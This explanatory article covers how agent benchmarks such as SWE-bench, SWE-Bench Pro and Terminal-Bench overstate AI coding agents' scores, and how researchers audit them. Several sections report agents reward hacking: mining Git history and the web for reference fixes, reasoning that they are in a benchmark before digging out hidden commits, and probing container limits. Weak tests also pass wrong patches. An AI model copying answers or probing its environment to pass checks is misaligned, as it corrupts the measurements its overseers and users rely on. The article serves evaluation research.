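# Inflated agent benchmark scores: shortcut solutions that were counted as successes

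## How an agent benchmark turns a run into a score

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI agents, with software that decides whether the agent passed each one. An agent here is a language model that works on a task in steps and uses tools such as a command line or a web browser. The score is usually the percentage of tasks passed. AI companies quote it when they release a model, and practitioners use it to choose between products.

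An agent benchmark score can be too high because some runs pass even though the agent copied the answer or gave a wrong one that the check missed. Since 2024, researchers have found both kinds of run on the most widely quoted benchmarks, along with correct answers that the software marked wrong.

### One task, from bug report to score

Most coding benchmarks for agents copy the design of *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it by collecting about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept only those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

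One of them, psf/requests-2317, comes from Requests, a Python library for sending web requests. A user had reported that under Python 3.4 the library turned the method name b'GET', stored as raw bytes, into text that still contained the letter b and the quotation marks. The malformed request then returned a "404 Not Found" error.

The evaluation harness is the software that sets up each task, runs the agent and has the result graded. It first resets a copy of the repository (the project's code and its saved history) to the version the human developer started from when writing the fix. It does this inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and installed software. SWE-bench provides a separate container image for every task. The agent gets the code and the text of the bug report, but not the reference patch (the human-written fix) or the tests that came with it.

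In their own experiments, Jimenez and colleagues put the bug report and a selection of files into the prompt and had the model write a fix in one go, without an agent. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024) then introduced an agent, using a scaffold of the same name. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and runs its steps. This one lets the model open, search and edit files and run programs, one command per turn, and shows it 100 lines of a file at a time.

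SWE-agent, running GPT-4 Turbo, found the file that handles sessions, searched it for the faulty conversion and added a check that first decodes the method name if it arrives as bytes. It then wrote a short script that sent a request like the one in the bug report and got a "200 OK" back. The agent deleted the script and submitted its change. The full log of such a run, including every tool call and output, is called its trajectory.

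SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 286 tasks on the full benchmark. In 20 of them, the agent hit the cost limit before submitting anything, and the software collected whatever edits it had made up to then.

The grader is whatever decides pass or fail, and for SWE-bench it is a set of tests plus a script that reads their output. In the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues describe, what reaches it is only a patch, a file that lists lines to add and remove. The harness goes back to the original version of the code, installs the project, adds the test files from the human pull request and applies the agent's patch on top. If the patch does not fit, the harness attempts a small automatic repair, and if that fails too the task scores zero. Then it runs the tests and checks the log against two lists:

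- The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed once the human fix was in. They show whether the bug is gone.
- The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix. They show whether the agent broke something that used to work.

The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A task earns credit only if all of its tests pass, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure.

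The patch for Requests passed, although it differed from the reference patch, which called a conversion function the library already had. The tests check what the code does, so the agent can write it in any way that works. The benchmark score is the number of passes divided by the number of tasks, in this case 286 out of 2,294, or about 12.5%.

An agent's benchmark score reflects both the model and the scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

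### The benchmarks that recur

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 with the SWE-bench team. Ninety-three software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, and OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one of the three found a serious problem, about 68% of them. The remaining tasks are mostly small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the screeners rated 39% as fixes of under 15 minutes and another 52% as taking up to an hour. The benchmark was the standard measure of coding agents for a while, but OpenAI stopped using it in 2026 because, according to its article *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, scores increasingly depended on how much of the benchmark had been in a model's training data.

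SWE-Bench Pro was meant as a harder successor to SWE-bench. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and published 731 of them, and most quoted scores are for those 731. The reference patches average 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files for SWE-bench. Each task includes a written list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names that new functions must have. The best model at release, GPT-5, passed 23.3% of the public tasks. A year later, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 public tasks, leaving 642. The strongest system the paper tested, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold, passes 99.4% of the remaining tasks.

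Terminal-Bench also uses a container and tests, but for tasks beyond bug fixing. The agent works at a command line on jobs such as building a program or configuring a server, and tests then check the container's final state.

Cybench takes its tasks from capture-the-flag contests, in which security specialists break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a secret string, the flag. The agent passes a task if it submits the right string.

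WebArena gives the agent working copies of websites, including an online shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, and has it look something up or change something. Depending on the task, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one or checks the state of the site. A language model judges some free-text answers.

In OSWorld, the agent uses a mouse and keyboard to operate a whole desktop computer with ordinary applications. A script specific to the task then inspects the resulting files or settings.

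### Valid tasks, false passes and false fails

Dan and colleagues define a task as valid if the grader passes all solutions that do what the instruction asks and rejects all the rest. A grader can therefore make two kinds of error: rejecting a correct solution or passing an incorrect one.

A false fail is a run scored as a failure although its output is correct. OpenAI's example is a SWE-bench task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The person who reported the bug noted that one function ignores a setting called "copy" and asked whether something was missing. The hidden test, however, passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning with one exact wording. The developers settled on that wording in a discussion the agent never sees, so a reasonable fix fails.

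A false pass is a run scored as a success although its output is wrong or its answer was copied. One SWE-Bench Pro task left room for a false pass with wrong output. The agent had to add a cache to flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, but the tests covered only what happens when the cache hits an error. Dan and colleagues point out that a cache that never stores or returns anything would have passed.

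Copying can happen even on a valid task. If an agent finds the human fix and submits it, the solution satisfies the instruction, and a flawless grader will pass it. The definition of validity covers solutions but not how the agent got them. So even a benchmark with only valid tasks can count shortcut solutions, which pass without the agent doing the work the benchmark was built to test.

SWE-bench's construction guarantees that each task's tests reject the old code and accept the human fix. Whether they correctly judge other possible patches is an open question for each task. To screen tasks for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had developers rate whether the bug report was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. The developers did not separately rate whether the tests would accept invalid solutions, though they could mention this in a free-text field.

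False passes can enter the pipeline at four places.

An agent may be able to find an existing fix while it is working. The fix may be in the container, for example in repository history that the benchmark's builders failed to remove, or it may be on the web. In the Requests run, the "200 OK" suggests that the container had a network connection, which helped the agent test its fix and could also have helped it find one.

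Weak tests let through patches that are incomplete or that break something elsewhere. The flipt cache is one case. In another, noted by Brand and Denain, SWE-bench Verified runs only the tests in the test files that the human fix touched, so a patch that breaks a distant part of the project can still pass. They concluded that this might inflate reported scores.

An agent can influence its own grading when the tests run in the environment where it worked. The original SWE-Bench Pro harness ran its tests in the same sandbox the agent had used. Anything the agent had changed there outside its patch, such as a doctored copy of a library, was still in place when the tests ran and could change the verdict.

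Lenient language-model judges are a problem mostly outside coding, where the output may be a sentence or a screen state that no simple test covers. A model that reads the answer and decides whether it is correct can accept one that only sounds right.

### Shortcut share and inflation

Two measures describe how serious the shortcut problem is, and they can differ a great deal. The shortcut share is the fraction of passing runs in which an audit finds a shortcut. Inflation is the reported pass rate minus the rate the same agent gets with the shortcut closed and the grading correct.

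In an invented example, an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. A reviewer reads the 60 passing trajectories and finds that in 20 of them the agent looked up the published fix and submitted it, so the shortcut share is 20 out of 60, or 33%. The benchmark's operators then block access to the fixes and rerun all the tasks. The agent solves 15 of those 20 tasks on its own and fails 5, and the other results don't change. The pass rate falls to 55%, so the inflation is 5 percentage points. The 15 tasks that the agent could solve without copying count toward the shortcut share but not the inflation.

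For copying alone the relation is

inflation = pass rate × shortcut share × fraction of copied tasks the agent cannot solve unaided

which here gives 0.60 × 0.33 × 0.25, or 0.05. With the same share of 33%, the inflation could have been anything from zero to 20 points. Reading trajectories therefore cannot settle how much a score is inflated, and it takes a repeat of the evaluation with the leak closed to find out. Grading errors shift the result again. If the grader had also rejected four correct patches, the true rate would be 59% and the inflation only one point, and with enough false fails it would be negative.

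The two measures differ in practice. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. Some of the other 114 were probably within the model's ability but failed by chance, because agents' results vary between runs. In a separate experiment with three models and three scaffolds on the same 642 tasks, the team attributed 65% of the variance in outcomes to variation not explained by the task, model or scaffold.

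### Why these passes went unnoticed

A leaderboard records outcomes, so a pass achieved by copying a solution looks the same as one achieved by debugging. The difference is visible only in the trajectory.

Trajectories are hard to read. Bula, Pujar and colleagues (2025) write in *SeaView*, a paper on software for viewing them, that a single trajectory can exceed 128,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), more than many models could take in at once. They add that researchers had put far more effort into improving agents than into tools for inspecting what they do. The experiment with three models and three scaffolds alone produced 5,778 trajectories.

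People who examined runs closely mostly looked at failures. The developers of SWE-agent read trajectories for failure modes to write better tips into the prompt. Deng and colleagues sorted failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro by type of error. Brand and Denain looked for faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified by examining 40 that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved. Studying failures is a sensible way to improve an agent or find unfair tests, but it will almost never turn up a false pass, because a false pass is counted as a success. Some work does examine successes. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) mentions AgentLens, a system that scores the process behind a run to expose solutions that pass the tests by a flawed route.

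There were also fewer false passes to find at first. When the best model resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench, it passed only about 45 tasks, and a model that writes its patch in one go cannot look anything up. Dan and colleagues observe that stronger agents run into task flaws that earlier agents never reached, and use the environment in ways the harness was not designed for. A benchmark can therefore start to produce false passes even if its tasks stay the same.

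## Answers left within the agent's reach

Every SWE-bench container holds a copy of the project's version history, which includes the fix the agent has to write unless the people who build the container remove it. Agents have also found answers on the web, and a few developers have put answers into the scaffold.

### What a reset leaves behind

Most open-source projects keep their history in Git, a version-control program. When a developer saves a set of changes, Git stores a commit, which contains a snapshot of the whole project, the author's name, a message and the identity of the previous commit. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) traces the leak to the way Git stores these snapshots. Git keeps every commit, and every version of every file, as an object that it never alters. It keeps track of these objects with references, which are names that point to commits. A branch points to the newest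 commit in a line of work, and a tag marks one particular commit, usually a release.

The benchmark's builders run a hard reset to return a container to the day before a fix. The reset moves a branch to an older commit and rewrites the project's visible files to match, but it leaves the later commits in Git's storage.

After a repository is reset to an earlier commit, an agent can reach later commits in several ways. Another branch or a tag may still point to a later commit, and from there the agent can use Git to trace the history back through the commits in between. The reflog, Git's log of where each reference used to point, may list the commit that was current before the reset. Even a commit that no reference leads to remains until Git's clean-up routine deletes it, and by default the routine keeps recent objects and anything still in the reflog.

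Once an agent has the commit that fixed the issue, it can use Git to compare that commit with the previous one and see the reference patch. In a SWE-bench task, the later history usually also contains the hidden tests, because they were added with the fix.

The copy of the repository in a container includes development up to the day the container was built. Some SWE-bench tasks date from 2015, so a container built for one of them in 2025 includes ten years of later development.

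### From a side note to a confirmed leak

In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations of AI models, released a public set of SWE-bench containers. The institute's engineer had cut the full set from 684 to 67 gibibytes, partly by letting tasks from the same project share one copy of the project's history. While doing this, the engineer examined the official setup script, which downloads the whole repository, resets it to the right commit and removes the link to GitHub.

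The engineer also asked whether the commit history should be there at all. A model should see the earlier history, as a human developer would, but nothing from after the fix. The engineer thought a model could get around the reset through a later version tag or leftover commits. They considered this "unlikely to be a problem currently", but thought it might become one with future models. The history stayed in because the release was supposed to match the official containers exactly.

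By September, Jacob Kahn had reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents, including one running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, had looked up commits later than the one the repository was reset to and found the fix there. In a task from pytest, a Python testing tool, an agent wrote that the bug was already fixed in later versions and that it would apply the same change.

Members of the SWE-bench team replied that they had believed their code for hiding the later history was sufficient, and that they had now corrected it. They added that only the more recent models seemed to use the leak, and only in a small fraction of tasks. That may well be right, but nobody had counted the cases. The investigators described their check as a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to go through existing trajectories.

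Other benchmarks built the same way had the same leak. A user reported it on SWE-Bench Pro that year. Adams, Patankar and Martin later found it in Multi-SWE-bench, which extends the SWE-bench design to more programming languages (*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, 2026). They also found it in the code that builds the containers for SWE-PolyBench, another multi-language benchmark, but not in its published containers. The SWE-bench Multilingual developers had removed the other branches but left tags in place, some of which may lead to the solution.

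The clearest effect on a published score came around the start of 2026 with IQuest-Coder-V1, an openly available coding model from IQuestLab. The lab claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which would have put the 40-billion-parameter model ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Readers of the trajectories, which the lab had also published, soon noticed the agent looking up later commits in the repository history. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from that history.

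According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review on a technology blog, IQuestLab then repeated the evaluation in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. The first run had used outdated containers that still held the later commits, so the leak kept producing false passes even after the SWE-bench team had fixed it in newer ones.

A score of 81.4% on 500 tasks is 407 passes, and about 100 of those, a quarter, were copied. Counting every copied pass as a failure would lower the score to about 61%, but the corrected score is only 5.2 points lower, a difference of 26 tasks. If nothing else changed between the runs, the agent solved about three quarters of the copied tasks without the leak. This estimate is rough, because results vary from run to run and both scores are the lab's own.

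### The weekend jump at Poolside

The leak in SWE-Bench Pro was still there in spring 2026, when it turned up during a training run at Poolside, an AI company that builds coding models. Poolside was training its model Laguna M.1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, such as passing tests. One Monday the team found that a run's score on SWE-Bench Pro had, as Adams and colleagues put it, "leapt 20%" over the weekend, to about 64%. The earlier score was about 44% if they meant percentage points, or about 53% if they meant a relative increase.

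Either way, the model would have taken first place on the leaderboard. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives its size as 225.8 billion parameters, and Adams and colleagues describe the models it would have overtaken as much bigger and more mature. The team immediately suspected a shortcut because no other benchmark showed a comparable rise.

The trajectories confirmed that an agent had found the answer in the repository's history. In a task from Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, the agent said it would check the history for a "reference implementation" and searched all commits, including future ones, for the name of the function it had to change. It picked the most promising result, wrote that this was exactly what it needed, and displayed the complete patch. The whole search took three steps.

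Poolside removed everything outside the current branch from the containers, reviewed more runs, and found that agents were now looking for the project on GitHub. In a task from Django, a Python framework for websites, the agent tried to download a fresh copy of the repository and search its commits for the feature named in the bug report. The team experimented with blocking GitHub. This was awkward because the harness needed the site to install software, and because an agent can have good reason to read the source code of a library the project depends on. The block worked well for SWE-bench-style benchmarks.

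Adams and colleagues saw agents then turn to other sites, searching web archives, package registries (the servers from which programmers install published libraries) and Bitbucket, a code-hosting service like GitHub. In a task from astropy, an astronomy library, the agent tried to download a published release and extract the file it had to repair. It said it was looking at a much older version, from before recent changes. If a later change introduced the bug, an older release can contain the working code.

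Many of these searches failed. The commands that Adams and colleagues reproduce from the Django and astropy tasks both ended in errors. Their post does not give the run's score after each leak was closed, so it is unclear how much of the 64% the model could have scored without help. The score rose on only one benchmark, which suggests that copying accounts for most of the jump.

Poolside's model was not a special case. Adams and colleagues found similar behaviour in other popular agents and models.

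### Answers on the web

Any benchmark built from public repositories has its answers online, because each project publishes the fixes it accepts. For a strong agent with web access, this can matter more than the repository history in the container. Cursor, which makes a code editor, examined trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting and found that the model had located the accepted fix on the web in 57% of them and had searched the history in 9%.

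An agent can also infer from the container that an answer exists. Cursor describes a SWE-bench Multilingual task from jq, a program for processing structured data, in which the agent used the container's copy of jq to try to reproduce a bug reported in 2019. The benchmark's builders had assembled the container after the project fixed the bug. An agent that can't reproduce a bug with the installed program has good reason to suspect that a newer version contains the solution.

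Some benchmarks publish their own answer keys. NetArena tests agents on managing computer networks, and its public GitHub repository contains all 5,000 questions of one application with their correct answers. An agent that can read the repository only has to look up the question. Wang and colleagues found this with BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to search benchmarks for flaws. They also found stored answers within agents' reach on WebArena. An agent could therefore get a high score by copying, but these findings don't show that any published score came about that way.

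Terminal-Bench 2.0 is less exposed because its tasks do not come from fixes in public repositories, but agents have found relevant material online for it too. One task asks the agent to extract the moves from a video of a very fast playthrough of Zork I, a text adventure game. Adams and colleagues point to a run in which GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, searched a site that collects such playthroughs for a written list of the commands. Cutting off network access would have prevented this, but it would also have made the task impossible, because the agent has to download the video from YouTube.

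It is not always obvious whether a search counts as copying. In another Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to work out how a program rendered an image and rebuild it. Searching for related problems, it found smallpt, a small rendering program, on its author's website. The program was a useful model but not the solution. Adams and colleagues declined to call this cheating, since much of a software engineer's work is finding solved problems that resemble the current one.

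Terminal-Bench's maintainers define reward hacking as exploiting a loophole to resolve a task without showing the capability the task was meant to measure, and they give such runs a score of zero. The Zork case meets this definition because the agent was supposed to get the moves out of the video. The smallpt case is less clear, because it depends on whether the task's designer wanted to test knowledge of rendering or the ability to get a rendering program working.

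### Answers supplied by the scaffold

Whoever submits a leaderboard entry controls the agent's scaffold and can put answers in it. The Terminal-Bench maintainers distinguish cheating from reward hacking. They call it cheating when a submitter changes the benchmark to the agent's advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks. Entries that do this are removed from the leaderboard.

Two developers lost their places for this reason. OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside the program file of its agent, OB-1, and apologised publicly after they were discovered. It had previously had to resubmit an entry to Terminal-Bench 1.0 because it had changed the time limits, which it said it had not known was against the rules. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded the folder with each task's tests during setup. The company said this happened by accident when it adapted its internal testing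 code for the submission, and the maintainers invited it to submit again.

Neither case reflects on the model, which used the solution its scaffold gave it and would get an ordinary score in a different scaffold. The passes are still false, and a leaderboard reader would probably have credited them to a well-designed scaffold. That guess would have been reasonable, since a legitimate scaffold can also raise a model's score a great deal.

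The agent in ForgeCode's entry starts each task by writing a file of notes and instructions for itself. In several runs, it downloaded the solution from the internet while preparing this file and copied it in, so the later steps began with the answer available. The developers had not supplied any answers, but they had designed the step in which the agent collected them. The maintainers treated this as reward hacking and changed the scores of those runs to zero, but did not remove the entry.

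### Searching where there is nothing to find

All of these agents had an answer available, or at least a network connection they could use to look for one. Gui tested what agents do when an answer is neither in the container nor within reach. The question came up by accident, when Gui was building tasks for training coding agents, read the trajectories of the difficult ones and noticed that models kept searching the history for future commits.

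For the experiment, Gui chose 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. All had produced mixed results in repeated runs, which Gui took as a sign that they were at the limit of the models' abilities. The containers had no network connection and very little installed software. Gui had removed all later commits from the history and deleted the leftover objects. The agents could read the code but not change it, and had to finish with a plan for the fix.

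Eight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families and a baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, attempted every task three times, for a total of 540 runs. All models used the same scaffold, tools and instructions, so Gui attributes differences between them to their training.

Gui sorted the searches into three levels of severity. At the lowest, the agent looks for later commits through branches or in the project's public repository. At the next, it searches Git's raw storage for commits that no reference leads to. At the highest, it leaves the repository and searches the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the source code or for the hidden tests, or probes the limits of the container. Listing the complete history does not count, since engineers do that routinely, and writing down a fix the model remembers from training does not count either.

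Nearly every model searched. Only two tasks drew no searches, and both were very small: correcting a malformed email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label to an image format. More models tended to search on tasks with more variable results. Some models searched far more than others. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched in nine, while Gui recorded only one suspicious action for Kimi K2.7 Code, a query about installed packages that Gui considers ordinary work on that task.

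DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went through all three levels in one run. The task involved a timing bug in the kernel's network code. The agent first looked for another copy of the kernel source on the disk. It then noted that the task looked like a benchmark, that benchmarks often copy a repository at an old commit, and that the fix might still be somewhere in the files. It checked the branches, looked for unreferenced commits, tried to reach the kernel's website, and searched the package cache. It found nothing and then wrote its plan.

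In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash was working on a video decoder, recalled that FFmpeg had a fix for the problem, and went straight to the project's public code to download it. When the download failed, the model tried again to check that the network was off, looked for later commits in the local copy, and then worked out the fix from the code.

The study counts attempts and does not measure inflation, because the agents had nothing to copy and no search could have turned a failure into a pass. The counting criteria are also broad. One search in any of the three runs is enough to mark a task, and the highest level includes some harmless actions, such as listing the system's header file folders. MiniMax M3.1 Flash was marked at that level on one of the 20 tasks, which was to add missing header files to a piece of FFmpeg code.

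Mixed results are also an unreliable sign of difficulty. They can mean that a task is at the limit of a model's ability, but a vague description or an erratic grader can also produce them. The copyright notice task was included on this criterion, although it requires little programming skill.

Claude Opus 4.8 made only one package query, on the same task as Kimi K2.7 Code's. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem people reported in 2025. This is difficult to reconcile with Cursor's figures for the same model, but the test conditions were very different. Cursor's agent had web access and ran at the highest setting, while Gui's ran in a sealed container and only had to write a plan. Gui's result is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves with web access.

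Gui argues that the searching is a shortcut models learned in training, but presents this as a position, not a result. Developers train coding models on many tasks made the same way as SWE-bench's. If some of those containers leak the fix, training rewards the models that look for it, and they keep looking when there is nothing to find. The similar sequences of commands across models fit this view. So does Poolside's jump, which happened during reinforcement learning, although Adams and colleagues do not say whether the training environments leaked.

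A more innocent explanation is that models learned to look for existing fixes from the work of experienced engineers, who search a project's history and check whether a newer version has already solved their problem. When the SWE-bench leak became public, some commenters argued that looking for an existing fix was a sign of intelligence, and that a person who found one would use it. This explanation could account for the searches through branches and releases, but it is less convincing for an agent that digs unreferenced commits out of Git's raw storage after noting that it is probably in a benchmark. Settling the question would require training two copies of one model, one in environments that leak answers and one in environments that don't, and Gui worked only with finished models.

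## Tests that accept wrong solutions

An agent with no answer to copy can still pass with a wrong patch if the tests do not check for the patch's error. Developers write the tests in a pull request for their own fix, and benchmark builders then use those tests to judge every other attempt, including attempts with errors the developer did not anticipate.

### A cache that stores nothing

Dan and colleagues found that the tests for the flipt task check the new cache only when an error occurs. The cache keeps copies of data so that the program doesn't have to fetch it again. The new code includes a function called setJSON, which stores a value, and one called getJSON, which looks up a value and reports whether it found one. When a lookup goes wrong, getJSON should report that it found nothing, so a version that always returns "false" passes the tests. A setJSON function that does nothing also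 passes.

The project's other tests are unlikely to catch a cache that stays empty, because the program fetches its data again every time, which makes it slower but does not change its answers. One more test, which stores a value and checks that looking it up returns the same value, would have caught the problem.

The developer of the real cache may have seen no need for that test, because they knew that their functions did something and colleagues could read the code before accepting it. The benchmark's grader has only the tests. The benchmark builders' check also misses this gap, because it confirms only that the tests reject the old code and accept the human fix, and the flipt tests do both.

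Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, divide weaknesses in tests into coverage gaps and semantic blind spots. In a coverage gap, the tests never run some of the code that the patch affects, such as a successful lookup in flipt. In a semantic blind spot, the tests run the code but do not check its behaviour closely enough. Their example is a Django task that requires changing how the framework passes a database password to another program. The function that starts the other program accepts only text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. The existing test uses a password that is already text, so it passed 25 submitted patches that leave out the conversion and fail if the password is a number.

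### Reading the passing patches

The most direct way to find such patches is to read them. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) took the 286 patches counted as passes in SWE-agent with GPT-4's 12.47% score on the full SWE-bench, and kept the 251 whose logs confirmed that every test had passed. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the reference patch and settled disagreements in a wider discussion.

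According to the paper, weak tests let through 78 of the 251 patches (31%). Of these, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the human fix. For another 82 patches, the bug report or its comments already contained the solution. That left 91 correct patches and lowered the score from 12.47% to 3.97%, although one passage of the paper gives the new score as 5.49%. Weak tests account for about 3.4 points of the drop, and most of the rest comes from the solutions in the bug reports and comments.

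OpenAI screened SWE-bench Verified mainly for unfair tasks, and some of its tests still accepted wrong solutions. Aleithan and colleagues rejected 25 of SWE-agent's 112 passes on the benchmark (22%) as incorrect or incomplete.

People can also misjudge patches by reading them. One of the patches labelled incorrect lets Django go through a set of items in reverse order. The reference patch reverses the dictionary that holds the items, while the agent's patch reverses the dictionary's keys. Aleithan and colleagues write that the two produce entirely different outputs, but reversing a dictionary in Python already means going through its keys in reverse, so the results should normally be the same. Counting a patch as wrong because it changes a different file from the reference patch is also doubtful, since some bugs can be fixed in more than one place.

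The team then collected 548 newer tasks, leaving out any with the solution in the bug report. By their count, an average of 68% of the passing solutions on these tasks were still wrong. This figure is much less reliable than the 31% because each of the four systems they ran passed only a few dozen tasks.

### Generating more tests

Test augmentation makes the check repeatable, because researchers can run a new test on any number of patches. It has four steps:

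1. A language model reads the bug report, the code and the existing tests, and writes additional tests.
2. The researchers run the new tests on the reference patch and on agents' patches that passed the original tests.
3. Where the results differ, a person decides whether the patch or the new test is at fault.
4. The researchers add the sound tests to the old ones and grade all earlier submissions again.

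Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, used GPT-4o to write the tests. For each task, the model picked the three test files where additions seemed most useful, narrowed the choice to particular functions and lines, and wrote 61 versions of the new tests. This cost an average of $1.60 per task. Boxi Yu is also the first author of SWE-ABS.

One of the weak tests they found is in seaborn, a charting library. The bug report asks for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in its inputs, x and y. In the original test, the same rows are missing from both inputs. The model added a test in which only x has a missing value. A patch from IBM's agent dropped the missing values from x and y separately, so in the new test the inputs ended up with different lengths and the code stopped with an error.

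UTBoost found weak tests in 36 tasks, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for those 26 tasks, and UTBoost's new tests rejected 92 of them. On SWE-bench Lite, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 such patches.

The team also found a fault in the evaluation harness, which identifies passing tests by searching the log for certain patterns. In one Django task, the log splits a test's result over two lines, and the harness read the second line, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. More than half of the tasks in both benchmarks had errors of this sort in their lists of tests. After the team corrected the log reader and the lists, 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified changed from passes to failures.

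Together, the new tests and the corrected log reader removed 345 false passes, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified. Correcting the log reader alone exposed nearly half of the false passes on Verified, and better testing by the projects' developers would not have prevented those.

The effect on the leaderboard was small. On Verified, Amazon's Q Developer agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, and the agent devlo fell from 54.2% to the same score. Eleven of the 45 entries changed rank.

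UTBoost can find a weak test only if an agent has already submitted a patch that exposes it, so its results depend on the mistakes agents were making in 2024. SWE-ABS ran UTBoost's added tests on 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents at the end of 2025, and the tests rejected 105, or about 1%.

### Comparing a patch with the human fix

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares their behaviour. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) applied it to 877 passing patches for SWE-bench Verified from the agents CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

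The researchers began with a simpler check that required no new tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed, so they ran the rest as well. To be fair to the agents, they ignored tests of coding conventions, such as trailing spaces, and repeated each suspicious test 20 times on the reference patch to exclude unreliable ones. On the full set of tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

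PatchDiff is a tool for checking patches that might still be wrong. It skips any patch that is identical to the reference patch apart from comments. For the others, it runs the project's tests and records which functions call which, to find functions that developers test directly and that lead to the changed code. It picks up to ten of these, gives GPT-4o mini the patch, the reference patch and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It then runs each test 20 times with each patch, and keeps the test only if it passes every time with one and fails at least once with the other.

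PatchDiff found a wrong solution to a task from SymPy, an algebra library. SymPy is supposed to reject points with imaginary coordinates, but when a setting called "evaluate" was off, it also rejected ordinary points. The reference patch corrects the check. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever the setting is off, so it accepts ordinary points but also imaginary ones. PatchDiff's test creates a point with imaginary coordinates while the setting is off and checks for an error, which only the reference patch produces.

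PatchDiff found behavioural differences in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). On the 133 patches where Wang, Pradel and Liu could compare the tools, PatchDiff found differences in 56, while two ordinary test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none. The ordinary tools are designed to run as much of the code as possible, not to find places where two patches behave differently.

A patch that behaves differently from the human fix is not necessarily wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu examined a sample of 77 of these patches, using the bug report, the developers' tests and the new tests. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. The bug report was often too vague to settle what the program should do. Of the 77 patches, 21 differed from the human fix because the agent had made an extra change, and only 4 because it had left a change out.

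The error rate is 11.0% when the patches that were certainly wrong are extrapolated to all 877 patches and those that only the developers' tests caught are included. This inflates scores by 6.4 points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the error rate would be about 31%.

### Planting faults in correct code

Mutation testing evaluates a program's tests. A tool makes a small change to correct code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests. If they all still pass, they do not check whatever the change broke. Weaker tests let more of these altered versions, called mutants, pass. Some mutants should pass, though, because they behave exactly like the original code.

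SWE-ABS combined mutation with test augmentation, using GPT-5. The model first writes new tests from the bug report, the reference patch and the existing tests, and rewrites any that seem tied to details of the human fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. The system then finds the lines of code that depend on the patch or affect it, and the model writes tests for the lines not yet covered.

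In the second stage, the model writes mutants of the reference patch that contain a subtle mistake but pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the reference patch. If a mutant that behaves differently passes, the model writes a test that rejects it. If one that behaves the same fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it. Because the system generates its own wrong patches, it doesn't depend on an agent having already made a particular mistake.

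The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches, or 19.8%, and affected 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 30 agents' scores fell by 14.56 points on average. There is reason to give partial credit for a copied answer but not for a wrong patch, so every rejected patch counts as a failure.

TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth, and its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. The agent live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro took the lead, although its score also fell, from 77.4% to 65.4%. All 30 agents changed rank, but only 2.4 points had separated the first five, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was still 0.82, where 1 would mean an unchanged order.

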